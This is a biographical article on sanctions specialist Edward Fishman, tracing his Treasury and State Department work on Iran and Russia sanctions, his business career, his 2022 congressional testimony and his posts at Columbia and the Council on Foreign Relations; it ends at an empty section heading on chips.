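# Edward Fishman: from State Department sanctions official to Columbia scholar

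## Who is Edward Fishman, and how did he come to work on sanctions?

Edward Fishman is an American specialist in economic statecraft, the use of economic tools to reach foreign-policy goals, and the author of the 2025 book *Chokepoints*. Since January 2026 he has directed the Greenberg Center, the geoeconomics program of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank. He is also an adjunct professor at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA) and a senior research scholar at Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy (CGEP).

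| Years | Post | Organization |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Special assistant to the under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence | Treasury Department |
| 2012–2013 | Assistant editor | *Foreign Affairs* |
| 2013–2014 | Iran officer, sanctions office | State Department |
| 2014 | Special assistant to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Defense Department |
| 2014–2015 | Russia and Europe lead, sanctions office | State Department |
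| 2015–2017 | Member, Policy Planning Staff | State Department |
| 2017 | Business development manager | IronNet Cybersecurity |
| From 2017 | Outside fellow (part-time) | Atlantic Council; Center for a New American Security |
| 2018 | Strategy and finance | Zoox (self-driving vehicles) |
| From 2019 | Director | Via (transit software) |
| By July 2022 | Senior research scholar; adjunct professor | Columbia University |
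| From January 2026 | Senior fellow and center director | CFR |

The dates up to 2019 come from Columbia SIPA's *Edward Fishman*, a CV whose newest entry is from April 2021. The Columbia line comes from *Edward Fishman* (2022), a biography on the website of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The biography matches the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Edward Fishman* almost sentence for sentence, so it hardly counts as an independent source. CFR announced the latest appointment in *CFR Welcomes Edward Fishman as Senior Fellow and Director* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Edward Fishman* now lists him as a former fellow.

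### Sanctions, export controls and the agencies behind them

Sanctions are legal limits on trade, finance or travel that a government imposes to change or punish the conduct of a state, company or person. A few US programs, such as those on Cuba, Iran and North Korea, cover a whole country and prohibit most dealings between Americans and anyone there. Most programs target particular people, banks or firms. The government puts them on a list, freezes whatever they own in the United States, and forbids Americans to do business with them. The main list has roughly 12,000 names.

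Export controls are rules that require a government license to sell certain goods or technology, such as advanced chips, abroad. Financial sanctions instead restrict whom a bank or company can pay.

Three departments do most of the work. At the Treasury, the Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps the main sanctions list and administers financial sanctions. At Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security runs most export controls. The State Department does much of the diplomacy, and its Office of Economic Sanctions Policy and Implementation (the "sanctions office" in the table) helps design measures and negotiate them with other governments. Fishman has worked at the Treasury and at State, but his curriculum vitae shows no post at Commerce. He therefore knows financial sanctions from working on them in government and export controls mostly as an analyst, which matters a little for his later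 writing on chips.

### Education

Fishman graduated cum laude from Yale in 2011 with a BA in history. His CV also lists a 2010 fellowship in Yale's Studies in Grand Strategy program and a prize-winning article on Britain, German unification and the European state system of the 1870s. In a September 2026 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *How I Got My Career in Foreign Policy*, he credited six teachers with getting him hooked on foreign policy: Donald Kagan, John Gaddis, Paul Kennedy, Charles Hill, Adam Tooze and Walter Russell Mead. Most of them taught war, diplomacy and the rise and decline of great powers. Tooze, an economic historian, came closest to the subject Fishman later took up.

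At Yale he also edited *The Politic*, a student political journal. He told CFR he had noticed that two earlier editors, Fareed Zakaria and Gideon Rose, went on to *Foreign Affairs*, and that he hoped to become a "scholar-practitioner" himself. The Politic's *Our History* confirms that both men ran the journal in the 1980s, when it was called *Yale Political Monthly*.

Fishman then earned an MPhil in international relations, with distinction, from Cambridge in 2012. He earned his third degree, a Stanford MBA, in 2019 as part of his later move into business.

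Fishman does not appear to hold a doctorate. His curriculum vitae and his official biographies from CFR, CGEP and SIPA list only the same three degrees. The Israeli newspaper Globes called him "Dr." in *איך מנהלים מלחמה כלכלית* (2026), a Hebrew version of one of his *Foreign Affairs* essays, but that looks like the newspaper's mistake.

### Why economic power?

Fishman has explained at least twice, in similar terms, how he came to work on sanctions. In his courses, he learned that he was living in a "unipolar moment", with the United States perhaps the strongest state in history. Meanwhile, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were going badly. In *Chokepoints* (2025), Anderson and Fishman's podcast for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, he described his puzzlement at how a country could be "so powerful and yet so incapable". Iran made the problem more pressing, because its nuclear program was advancing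 and Washington had little appetite for a third war.

Then he read a magazine profile of Stuart Levey, a Treasury official who was traveling the world to talk banks out of doing business with Iran. Fishman called this a "light bulb moment" because it made him think American economic power might settle the nuclear dispute peacefully.

Fishman told this story himself, long after the event, but the parts that can be checked hold up. The profile is *Stuart Levey's War* (Wright, 2008), which the journalist Robin Wright published in the *New York Times Magazine* on November 2, 2008. Fishman's dates are less exact. On the podcast he placed his student days in the "mid 2000s" and linked them to the Iran debate of 2005, but his 2011 BA suggests that he arrived at Yale in about 2007, which fits the profile's publication date.

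### What Levey's sanctions did that embargoes had not

Levey held a new job. The Senate confirmed him in July 2004 as the first under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Stuart A. Levey*. The model he inherited was the embargo, and the most recent large example was the one on Iraq. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Economic Warfare, With Edward Fishman*, Fishman described what that embargo took: the backing of the UN Security Council, and a naval force with sailors from twenty countries that inspected ships around the clock for thirteen years. Many in Washington still judged it a failure. (Fishman thinks they were partly wrong, since inspectors later found that the embargo had badly hampered Saddam Hussein's weapons programs.)

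According to Wright, Levey got his idea at breakfast in Bahrain in January 2006, when he read in a local newspaper that a big Swiss bank had cut off business with Iran. No government had ordered it to. If one bank could decide Iran was not worth the risk, others might too, and Iran depended on foreign banks for its trade.

He began by trying to persuade banks. By late 2008 he had made more than 80 foreign visits and spoken to more than 60 banks. He brought evidence, such as $50 million that US intelligence had traced from Iran's Bank Saderat, through a London subsidiary, to a charity affiliated with the Lebanese group Hezbollah. He also warned the banks that Iranian clients asked their counterparts to strip identifying details from payments, so a bank could be serving a weapons program without knowing it. Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, told Wright, "It's not sanctions in the traditional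 sense."

During the talks, the Treasury also took formal action, blacklisting Iran's largest banks one after another, each for specific conduct such as financing missile work. Levey argued for this targeted approach at a December 2008 event. He said that broad trade sanctions had acquired a bad reputation and that it was easier to build a coalition of governments and companies against named wrongdoers, according to the Wilson Center's summary, *To Deal With Iran, Treasury Dept. Addresses Its Private-Sector Financiers*.

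The dollar gave the campaign its force. A Chinese bank that needs to pay for Saudi oil, for example, may hold few Saudi riyals, and the Saudi bank may hold little Chinese currency, so the two settle in dollars, usually through accounts at a bank in New York. The payment therefore passes through American jurisdiction even though neither party is American. According to Fishman, the dollar is on one side of about 90 percent of foreign-exchange trades. He calls the dollar a chokepoint, meaning a part of the world economy that one country dominates and others cannot soon replace.

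Iran had been clearing dollar payments through American banks under an exception to the older US sanctions. Levitt writes in *Financial Sanctions* that this "U-turn" rule let an American bank clear a dollar payment for an Iranian party as long as it did not directly debit or credit an Iranian account. The Treasury withdrew the exception from Bank Saderat in 2006 and from every other Iranian bank in late 2008. After that, Iran could no longer lawfully clear its oil trade in dollars through American banks.

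Some foreign banks were still willing to deal with Iran in other currencies, and for them the United States had secondary sanctions. A primary sanction forbids Americans to deal with, for example, Iran's Bank Melli, while a secondary sanction shuts a Dubai bank out of the US financial system for dealing with Bank Melli. The foreign bank has to choose between Iran and the dollar, and almost any international bank would choose the dollar.

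Treasury officials told Wright that they made no such threat, while foreign bankers insisted that it was always implicit. Fishman said plainly in 2025 that Levey could threaten a bank's access to the dollar system, and the bankers' version seems more believable. In any case, Congress wrote the threat into law in 2010.

A Treasury office could now use signatures and meetings to do some of what had once required a fleet, and private banks did most of the enforcement. Fishman's contrast with the Iraq embargo is slightly oversimplified, because the Security Council acted against Iranian banks from 2006 onward. Levitt thought highly of the American measures but still considered sanctions most effective when many countries joined in.

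The measures had a limited effect at first. By December 2008, more than 90 banks had cut back their Iranian business, and Wright estimated at the Wilson Center that the measures had raised the cost of Iran's imports by about 20 percent. But oil revenue protected the government, traders turned to informal money-transfer networks, and small merchants suffered more than the Revolutionary Guard's businesses. Gary Hufbauer, a leading scholar of sanctions, told Wright that banking sanctions worked as pressure but would probably not change Iran's nuclear policy.

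Fishman concedes much of this. He told CFR that when Levey left office in 2011, Iran was cut off from international finance but its economy was "still chugging along" because nobody had targeted its oil sales. Levey's successor, David Cohen, worked out a compromise with Congress to do so. The United States would sanction foreign banks that did business with Iran's central bank, which collected the oil money, but would exempt banks from any country that cut its purchases of Iranian oil every six months. By Fishman's figures, Iran's oil sales fell from 2.5 million barrels a day to 1 million within eighteen months.

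### First jobs: the Treasury, then *Foreign Affairs*

Cohen was also Fishman's first boss. Fishman had applied for a Treasury internship, and by what he calls "sort of a random circumstance" his name reached Cohen, who hired him as special assistant. He started within a week of graduating. A year later, *Meet America's sanction cops for Iran* (Cadei, 2012) described the office as a small, little-known bureau trying to hurt Iran enough to bring it back to negotiations without upsetting oil markets or partners such as India and Japan. Fishman's biographies give his title there but not his duties, so they are no basis for crediting him with any part of the oil measures. His curriculum vitae dates the job to 2011 alone, and he had finished his Cambridge degree by 2012.

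After Cambridge, he became an assistant editor at *Foreign Affairs*. He told CFR that he saw the job "more as a continuation of my education" than as a start in journalism. It did give him a chance to write, and in April 2013 he and Benjamin Alter published an article in *The Atlantic* on why the Iranian nuclear standoff would not end soon and another in *The New York Times* on the drawbacks of energy independence.

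Fishman went from the Treasury to Cambridge, then to *Foreign Affairs*, then to the State Department. Several official biographies give a different order. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Edward Fishman* says he "began his career as an editor at Foreign Affairs", a phrase CGEP also uses, and Columbia SIPA's *Eddie Fishman* puts the editing job "prior to his government service". Both statements are wrong if the Treasury job counts, and it should. His curriculum vitae lists the Treasury in 2011 and the magazine in 2012 and 2013, CFR's own announcement of January 2026 gives the same years for the magazine, and he has twice described going to the Treasury straight from Yale. Perhaps the biographies don't count the Treasury job because he was an assistant there for only a few months.

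Fishman served in government continuously from 2013 to 2017. CFR's biography says he served "between 2011 and 2017", which gives the correct start and end dates but includes time he spent at a university and a magazine during a good part of the first two years. By the end of Barack Obama's first term, he told CFR, he "missed being in the action", and in 2013 he joined the State Department through a Presidential Management Fellowship, a federal program that recruits people with advanced degrees. He joined the Iran sanctions team shortly before Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president that June.

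## What did he do on Iran and Russia at the State Department?

At the State Department, Fishman worked on sanctions against Iran and Russia. Iran froze its nuclear program within months of his arrival, but Russia still held Crimea three years after the first measures against it, and the war in eastern Ukraine went on.

### The Iran team

The sanctions office he joined is part of the State Department's Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs. *The rebirth of the State Department's Office of Sanctions Coordination* (Fried and Fishman, 2021) says the office has a prominent role in measures against key sectors of the Iranian and Russian economies, while other bureaus handle issues such as terrorism and weapons proliferation. Its staff report to a deputy assistant secretary, a post Peter Harrell held from 2012 to 2014. In a talk for the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies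 (2020), a later holder of the post listed Venezuela, North Korea, Iran, Russia, Syria and Nicaragua among the office's programs.

The heaviest pressure on Iran was already in place when Fishman arrived. The 2012 rules pushed buyers to cut their purchases of Iranian oil and limited how Iran could use the money it still earned. A Chinese refinery, for example, had to pay into an escrow account in China, and Iran could spend the balance only on trade with China. Fishman pointed out in a February 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *American Power in the Age of Economic Warfare*, that this gave China a reason to comply, because the money could buy only Chinese exports. He said such accounts around the world held about $100 billion within eighteen months.

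Iran and six world powers concluded the Joint Plan of Action on November 24, 2013. Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5 percent, dilute or convert its stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent, halt further advances at its main nuclear sites and admit inspectors daily. In return, it got $4.2 billion of its frozen money in installments, a suspension of sanctions on petrochemicals, precious metals and cars, and a promise of no new nuclear sanctions during the agreement's six-month term. The parties later extended that term.

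The United States kept up the pressure mainly by conceding little. It stopped pressing buyers to reduce their oil purchases further, but it kept the banking sanctions and the escrow system. The cash released was about 4 percent of the sum Fishman describes as trapped. Banks also had a new reason to avoid Iran. In mid-2014, during the talks, the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling payments for Iran and other countries under US sanctions. Prosecutors and regulators handled that case, not Fishman's office.

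According to the Atlantic Council's biography, he developed policies to strengthen implementation and maintain pressure during the negotiations. It names no particular policy.

Fishman told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2026 that the sanctions on Iran had "worked," though he and his colleagues had been surprised to get the interim agreement. His surprise is believable, since his article predicting a long standoff had come out only seven months before the agreement. He told ChinaTalk that the final nuclear deal of 2015 was the high point of American economic warfare this century. By his account, Republicans reply that the sanctions were working so well that keeping them in place longer would have won better terms.

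Sanctions probably brought Iran to the table, but they do not explain the terms on their own, because Washington had also changed its position. The interim agreement accepted that a final deal would leave Iran some enrichment, which the Bush administration had long refused. Iran had also installed thousands of centrifuges while the sanctions tightened. President Trump withdrew from the resulting 2015 deal in 2018.

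### On loan to the Pentagon

In 2014 Fishman also served as a special assistant to General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer. He worked in the Chairman's Action Group, which does strategic planning. His biographies give his title but not what he produced there.

On the Lawfare podcast with Anderson, Fishman recalled how rigorously the military plans for contingencies and rehearses those plans in exercises. For economic warfare, he said, officials instead scramble to the Situation Room when a crisis comes and "spitball" about options. He has since argued for a standing institution to plan for economic warfare.

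### From asset freezes to lending limits

Fishman told Lawfare that the United States had no Russia sanctions program when Russia seized Crimea, and that he volunteered for the job as a young official willing to work long hours. He became the Russia and Europe lead in the sanctions office.

The first measures were asset freezes. *Sanctions Actions Pursuant to Executive Orders 13660, 13661 and 13662* (2014), a notice from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, sets out the legal steps. An order of March 6, 2014, let the Treasury freeze the US property of people who threatened Ukraine's stability or territory. A second order, on March 16, responded to Russia's military deployment in Crimea and allowed freezes on Russian officials' property. On March 20 the administration froze the assets of Bank Rossiya, 16 more officials and four businessmen close to the Kremlin. The bank had $572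 million frozen in the following months, according to Ashford's *Not-So-Smart Sanctions*.

President Obama signed a third order on March 20 that allowed sanctions on whole sectors of the Russian economy, but the administration did not use that power for almost four months. According to Harrell (2015), in *Lessons from Russia for the Future of Sanctions*, officials hesitated because Russia's economy was twice the size of those of all other countries under significant US sanctions combined, and because Russia supplied about a third of Europe's natural gas. They also hoped the threat alone might deter Moscow.

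On April 28 the United States added seven officials and 17 companies to its sanctions list, including Igor Sechin, the head of the oil company Rosneft. In the White House's *Background Conference Call on Ukraine Sanctions*, an official said it made no sense "to cock every bullet in our gun" yet. The call also included an admission that President Putin's calculus "has not changed sufficiently".

Sectoral sanctions followed on July 16. They bar certain dealings with named firms without freezing all their assets. The U.S. Treasury's *Announcement of Treasury Sanctions on Entities Within the Financial Services and Energy* (2014) named two banks, Gazprombank and VEB, and two energy companies, Rosneft and Novatek. Americans could still trade with all four and process their payments, but could no longer lend to them for more than 90 days or buy new shares in the banks.

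The next day, separatists in eastern Ukraine shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, killing almost 300 people, most of them Europeans. The European Union, which had been reluctant to go this far, imposed its own financial restrictions within two weeks. The Treasury added three more banks on July 29, and on September 12 it tightened the limits and listed Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

| New borrowing barred for | From July 16, 2014 | From September 12, 2014 |
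|---|---|---|
| Listed banks | More than 90 days | More than 30 days |
| Listed energy companies | More than 90 days | More than 90 days |
| Rostec (defense conglomerate) | No such limit | More than 30 days |

If an American bank had lent money to VTB, one of the banks listed on July 29, for 60 days on August 1, the loan would have been lawful because the limit was then 90 days. The same loan on September 15 would have broken the new 30-day limit. The August loan could have run until September 30, but VTB could not then have renewed it for another 60 days. Any rollover had to meet the 30-day limit, according to the law firm Shearman's *Sanctions Round Up Third Quarter 2014* (2014).

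The sanctions were designed to make it hard for Russian companies to refinance their debts. Harrell writes that these companies needed about $120 billion of outside financing in 2015 just to replace maturing debts. If Western lenders would not renew the loans, the companies had to cut spending or ask the Russian government for money, and the strain would grow as more loans came due. Ordinary trade could continue, which limited the harm to Europe.

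The oil measures worked on a longer timescale. The September rules barred Americans from supplying goods, technology or most services to deepwater, Arctic offshore and shale oil projects involving five Russian companies, including Rosneft, Lukoil and Gazprom. Officials left current production alone because they feared a price shock.

### How much of this was Fishman's work?

Fishman played a "central role" in designing and negotiating the sanctions, according to his biographies from the Atlantic Council, the Center on Global Energy Policy and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. All three use that phrase, so they amount to a single source, probably one that Fishman supplied.

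People more senior than Fishman made the decisions. The Treasury secretary or OFAC's director issued the measures in consultation with State. Daniel Fried, State's coordinator for sanctions policy, led much of the diplomacy, and his office worked with an informal group of G7 members, the EU and countries such as Poland and Norway. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Russian Economic Sanctions and Energy Outlook* calls Fried "an architect" of the effort, and according to a Just Security biography, he crafted the sanctions. Harrell also credits economists and financial experts at the Treasury and elsewhere in the government.

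There is less outside confirmation of Fishman's part. His 2021 article with Fried says that he "worked closely" with the coordinator's office, which carries some weight because Fried co-wrote it. Lawfare's review of *Chokepoints* mentions his firsthand experience in government during this period. Both sources support the claim that he took part but don't establish that he was central. On the podcast, he described his role more modestly than the biographies do, saying he was lucky enough to "help create" the program and negotiate it with the EU. It is also unclear how much of 2014 he spent on Russia, since his CV gives only the years for the Iran, Pentagon and Russia jobs.

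The Columbia SIPA CV lists three State Department awards:

- a Superior Honor Award in 2014, for implementing the Joint Plan of Action
- a Meritorious Honor Award in 2014, for work creating the Russia sanctions program
- a Superior Honor Award in 2015, for revitalizing transatlantic policy toward Belarus

The Superior award is the higher of the two, so his best-known work earned him the lower one. The State Department gives both awards to groups as well as individuals, and it is unclear from his CV which kind he received.

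### Policy Planning under Kerry

From 2015 to 2017 Fishman served on the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's in-house group for strategy and long-range advice. He went from running one program to advising John Kerry on Europe and Eurasia and leading the staff's work on sanctions. The Atlantic Council's biography credits him with strategic plans for keeping the United States and Europe united on Russia sanctions, for a new pressure campaign against North Korea and for diplomacy around the Brexit referendum. He also managed the Foreign Affairs Policy Board, a panel of outside advisers, and represented the State Department in an interagency planning group. These descriptions come from his official biographies, which don't record how far Kerry followed his advice.

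### Did the Russia sanctions work?

The sanctions on Russia damaged its economy, though nobody can separate their effect cleanly from that of the fall in oil prices from over $100 a barrel to about $50 in late 2014. Russia's central bank spent more than $97 billion defending the ruble that year, and Harrell considers the sanctions a principal cause. Fried said in a talk at Columbia that the sanctions would have been somewhat less powerful overall with oil at $140 a barrel, as Leifheit reported in *Low Oil Price 'Multiplies the Force of Russian Sanctions'*. By June 2017, CNAS's *The Future of Transatlantic Sanctions on Russia* found clear but not crippling economic effects.

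The evidence that sanctions changed Russia's conduct is weaker. Harrell thought the threat of sanctions might have helped protect most of Ukraine's May 2014 election from interference and deter an attack on the port of Mariupol in early 2015. But he saw no change in Russia's broader aim of consolidating separatist territory, and he suspected that Moscow was escalating just short of what would trigger new sanctions.

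On March 20, 2017, *The Wall Street Journal* published Fishman's defense of the program, "We Built the Russia Sanctions to Last". The main 2014 restrictions did last, and were still in force when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. That is a low standard for success, however. Five days before the article appeared, Lorber told a Senate committee that Russian-backed forces were still routinely attacking Ukrainian villages despite one of the most sophisticated sanctions regimes ever built. Later that year Ashford argued that the measures had produced "no concrete policy gains", citing Russia's intervention in Syria and its meddling in the 2016 US election. She allowed that they might have discouraged further advances in Ukraine, but nobody could test that.

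Fishman has since become more critical. In *Make Russia Sanctions Effective Again* (2020), he wrote that effective sanctions combine clear aims, economic pressure and a credible offer of relief. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk that Obama should have hit Russia "much harder" in 2014. He was more forgiving of that year's decisions, which officials made in a hurry and without an established plan, than of those made after the second Minsk ceasefire agreement in February 2015. After that, he said, the administration "took its foot off the gas".

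He led the Policy Planning Staff's sanctions work for most of the period he criticizes there. He may have argued for tougher measures inside the department, but his published accounts of the job do not show it.

The best argument against harsher sanctions on Russia is that Europe might not have joined them. EU trade with Russia was worth about €369 billion a year, against $40 billion for the United States, so Europe had most of the leverage and would have borne most of the cost. Fishman's account supports this argument. He recalled that when the ruble crashed in the winter of 2014–15, the damage frightened European leaders, and they pushed for the second Minsk agreement partly to keep Russia's economy from collapsing.

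## How did he move from government to Columbia and the Council on Foreign Relations?

Fishman left the State Department in 2017 and spent most of the next five years at business school and in technology companies. During that time he kept writing about sanctions and held part-time fellowships at two Washington think tanks. By 2022 he was working at Columbia.

### Business school and three technology companies

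His first job after government was at IronNet Cybersecurity in Tysons Corner, Virginia, where his CV lists him as a business development manager in 2017. He probably stayed only a few months, because he finished his Stanford MBA in 2019 and the degree normally takes two years of full-time study. He graduated in the top 10 percent of his class.

In 2018 he worked in strategy and finance at Zoox, a self-driving vehicle company in Foster City, not far from Stanford. The date and place suggest a summer job between the two years of the degree, though his CV gives only the year. Later biographies group his jobs at Zoox and Via as "operating roles" at technology companies, which makes them look more alike than they probably were.

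In 2019, Fishman joined Via, which sells software that cities and transit agencies use to run their transport. His title was director, a management job rather than a board seat. According to CFR's biography, he built and managed the company's health transportation business, which helps public agencies and health-care systems get patients to and from care.

Via (2022) announced one such project on January 4, 2022, in Arlington, Texas, and quoted him as "Director of Via for Health". The city had offered on-demand public rides through Via since 2017. A major local hospital had found in 2019 that poor transportation kept people from getting care. Under the new arrangement, hospital staff could book rides for patients who were ready to leave but had no other way home. The city's existing drivers and vehicles carried these patients, so the project didn't need a separate fleet. It could also free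 beds occupied by patients waiting for rides. Via called the project the first of its kind in the United States, but had no results yet because the project was just launching.

The announcement confirms his title and gives an idea of the work. The statement that he built the business comes from his biographies. They also say he led efforts to bring autonomous vehicles into public transit, but they don't name a city or project.

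It is unclear when he left Via. He still worked there in January 2022, but his biography for a hearing that August leaves the company out. Columbia SIPA's biography of him is plainly old and still lists him as a director at Via.

### The think-tank fellowships

In 2017 Fishman became a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council's Eurasia Center and an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), in its program on energy, economics and security. People in such posts usually have a main job elsewhere and contribute articles, reports and talks. CNAS had already given him a fellowship for young national security professionals in 2016, while he was at the State Department. In July 2017 he, Elizabeth Rosenberg and Peter Harrell published a CNAS blueprint for new sanctions on North Korea, a subject he had worked on for Kerry.

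Business school interrupted this work. The selected writings on his CV include twelve pieces from 2017, two from 2018 and one from 2019, then six from 2020 and five from the first months of 2021.

The Atlantic Council and CNAS both list him as a former fellow, but neither gives an end date. CNAS still displays articles from around the time his book was published in 2025, so that fellowship may have lasted until then. His biographies on Columbia's websites, including the one at the Center on Global Energy Policy, still describe both fellowships as current.

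### Two posts at Columbia

SIPA is Columbia's graduate school for public policy and international affairs. CGEP is a research center within SIPA that studies energy policy and publishes work for governments and the public. Fishman holds two posts at Columbia, neither of which is a tenured professorship. As a senior research scholar he does research and writes, and as an adjunct professor he teaches particular courses part-time.

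He started between April 2021, when his CV listed no Columbia job, and July 2022, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave both titles in his witness biography. The best guess is early 2022 or slightly before, because Columbia SIPA lists media appearances of his from late February 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, although someone could have added those entries later. He seems to have worked at both Columbia and Via at first, since a Columbia News profile calls him an adjunct professor and a CGEP "fellow", a more junior-sounding title, while he was still a director at Via.

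### His testimony on Russia and China

On August 3, 2022, Fishman testified for the first time before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000. The commission's *Hearing on Challenges from Chinese Policy in 2022* (2022) took place just after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and covered China's zero-COVID policy, the war in Ukraine and Chinese diplomacy in the Pacific. Fishman spoke on the Ukraine panel with Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, Emily Weinstein of Georgetown University and Sheena Chestnut Greitens of the University of Texas.

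His written testimony, *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine and Implications for Integrated Deterrence* (2022), begins with a failure he had seen from the inside, the delay of almost four months before the sectoral sanctions of 2014. Harrell attributed the delay to caution, but Fishman gave the more basic reason that nobody at State or the Treasury had the job of developing Russia sanctions, and nobody had studied which parts of Russia's economy were most exposed. In 2022, governments had months of warning and agreed on measures in advance, so they could act within days of the invasion.

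He then sorted economic statecraft by its aims, from the easiest to the hardest.

| Aim | Purpose | Fishman's example | His view of its use against China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stigmatization | To mark conduct as unacceptable | Sanctions on human rights abusers | Justified, but too weak as the main response to aggression |
| Attrition | To wear down a capability, such as a military | The 2022 measures against Russia | Promising before China gains a capability, much less so afterward |
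| Deterrence | To prevent an action by threatening harm | President Biden's failed threat to Russia in early 2022 | Promising if the threat is clear and credible |
| Compellence | To force an action through harm or the offer of relief | The 2015 Iran nuclear deal | Very unlikely to reverse an invasion of Taiwan |

After choosing an aim, officials need what Fishman called a theory of success, an explanation of how economic harm will produce the result they want. Sanctions might make the public angry enough to put pressure on a leader, turn powerful businesspeople against a policy, or keep a weapons program from getting parts. Each calls for different measures, and Fishman said officials seldom spell out which one they expect. They should do so before picking their tools and estimating the damage to other countries.

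China's economy was about ten times the size of Russia's, but Fishman thought its ties to the rest of the world made it vulnerable. China held 50 to 60 percent of its foreign-exchange reserves in dollar assets and conducted only 20 percent of its trade in its own currency. He pointed to the 2014 Russia sanctions as evidence that even moderate measures can hurt an integrated economy. He rated them a 2 on a scale where the Iran sanctions were a 10, yet he cited an estimate that they had reduced Russia's growth by 2.5 to 3 percent a year, though their effect is hard to separate from that of falling oil prices.

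He also warned that China could hit back much harder than Russia, and that its leaders might expect to outlast Western governments in a long economic conflict. He cited a Boston Consulting Group analysis which found that a complete ban on high-tech exports to China could cost American chipmakers almost 40 percent of their revenue.

Fishman's case for deterrence is the weakest part of his testimony, because deterrence had failed in his main recent example. He argued that President Putin may have underestimated the West. Nearly two-thirds of Russia's reserves were in dollars, euros, pounds or yen when Putin invaded Ukraine, and Fishman thought he would have moved the money if he had expected sanctions on the central bank. That is plausible, but a country with large reserves has few other places to put them, as Fishman said of China. Putin may also have expected the sanctions and thought taking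 Ukraine was worth enduring them.

Fishman's main recommendation was a permanent Economic Contingency Planning Committee, established by law and with its own budget. Its staff would draw up measures for crises such as an invasion of Taiwan, model their effects and test the plans in exercises. They could also look for American weak points, such as materials that would run short in a conflict with China. He also wanted a group of allies to coordinate measures against China, as the G7 had done against Russia.

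He also urged Congress to write red lines into law, along with a process for deciding whether a country had crossed one and a range of possible penalties. His model was a 2018 bill on election interference. Such a law would make a threat clearer, but it could leave a president less room to bargain in a crisis. Having a range of penalties eases that problem but leaves the other country less sure of what will happen.

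### Business experience and the classroom

Fishman's last recommendation to the commission was to train more people for this work. He said that designing good economic measures takes some fluency in finance, technology, business and regulation as well as diplomacy, which is his clearest reason for valuing business experience. Nearly every graduate program in international relations covered warfare and nuclear weapons, he said, but only a handful of courses taught this mix of skills. He also proposed that State Department officials spend time at the Treasury, and Treasury officials at the State Department. Introducing its 2026 interview with him, the Council on Foreign Relations said he considers technology and business experience "crucial to foreign policy".

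The testimony includes an example of why such knowledge matters. SWIFT, the Belgium-based network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, carries only messages. CIPS, a Chinese system sometimes described as its rival, moves the money for payments in Chinese currency, and about 80 percent of its transactions used SWIFT messages. A bank cut off from SWIFT can still send instructions by email, though this is slower and more awkward. Losing access to the dollar system is a much bigger problem. An official who confuses messaging systems with payment systems could choose the wrong sanction or overrate China's defenses against it.

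Fishman's own jobs at companies are only loosely related to sanctions work. Arranging hospital rides would not have taught him how dollar payments clear, but it may have taught him how companies weigh cost and risk, which is useful because banks and businesses carry out most sanctions.

He now teaches two of the courses he said were scarce. One is *Economic and Financial Statecraft*, a Columbia University seminar on how countries use economic, financial and technological ties as weapons. Its case studies are Iran's nuclear program, Russia's aggression in Ukraine and China's drive for technological supremacy. Fishman worked on the first two in government. The course also covers digital currencies and the effect of artificial intelligence on economic competition. In fall 2025 it had 19 students for 20 places and gave priority to those specializing in international finance and economic policy.

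The second seminar, listed in Columbia University's *Subject Listing* as "Geoeconomic Fragmentation", is about the breakup of the global economy into rival blocs. According to Columbia, its topics include efforts to move away from the dollar, the split in the world oil market, China's dominance of critical minerals and the race for leadership in AI. The seminar was full in spring 2026. Each seminar is worth 1.5 points, half the credit of a standard course, so his teaching load is light. The public catalog describes both courses but doesn't include reading lists.

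### Director at the Council on Foreign Relations

On January 15, 2026, CFR announced that Fishman would join as a senior fellow and direct its Maurice R. Greenberg Center for Geoeconomic Studies. He had previously worked at CFR's magazine, *Foreign Affairs*, and had become a CFR term member in 2020. *Edward Fishman on Economic Chokepoints* (2026), a Goldman Sachs Global Institute interview published the same month as the announcement, already gives his new title.

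The center studies how economics and international politics affect each other. In the Council on Foreign Relations announcement, the council's president, Michael Froman, mentioned trade, energy, immigration, monetary policy and financial markets. Fishman leads this work and the center's fellows. He researches how states use economic power and how their rivalry is changing the world economy.

Fishman's predecessor as director appears to have been Matthew Goodman, though the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) did not name one when it appointed Fishman. The council's *CFR Welcomes Matthew P. Goodman as Distinguished Fellow for Global Economic Policy* (2023) announced Goodman as director that September. Goodman had been an international economist at the Treasury and had handled Asian and international economic affairs at the White House, while Fishman came to the job from sanctions policy.

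He kept both Columbia posts, and the university lists him as teaching the fragmentation seminar again in spring 2027. In February 2026 Columbia's Institute of Global Politics announced a task force that he chairs with Jacob Lew, a former Treasury secretary. Lew warned in 2016 that overusing sanctions could drive business out of the American financial system. Fishman told the commission in 2022 that Lew was right about the trend, but he doubted that restraint would reverse it, because other governments had already seen from the Iran sanctions what they might face.

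### Advising and investing

Fishman also advises companies on geopolitical strategy and invests in early-stage technology start-ups, according to his publisher, Penguin Random House, and a 2026 speaker biography from the LSTA, a trade association for the loan market. In its announcement, CFR says he also advises young technology firms, which it describes as "mission-driven" companies that aim to advance US national interests.

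Fishman has disclosed the type of work, but his biographies do not name clients or investments or give amounts. His 2021 CV names one company, the San Francisco software firm Skiff, whose advisory board he joined in 2019. Unlike senior federal officials, scholars at private think tanks have no general legal duty to publish their holdings.

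## What has he argued about economic power and advanced chips?

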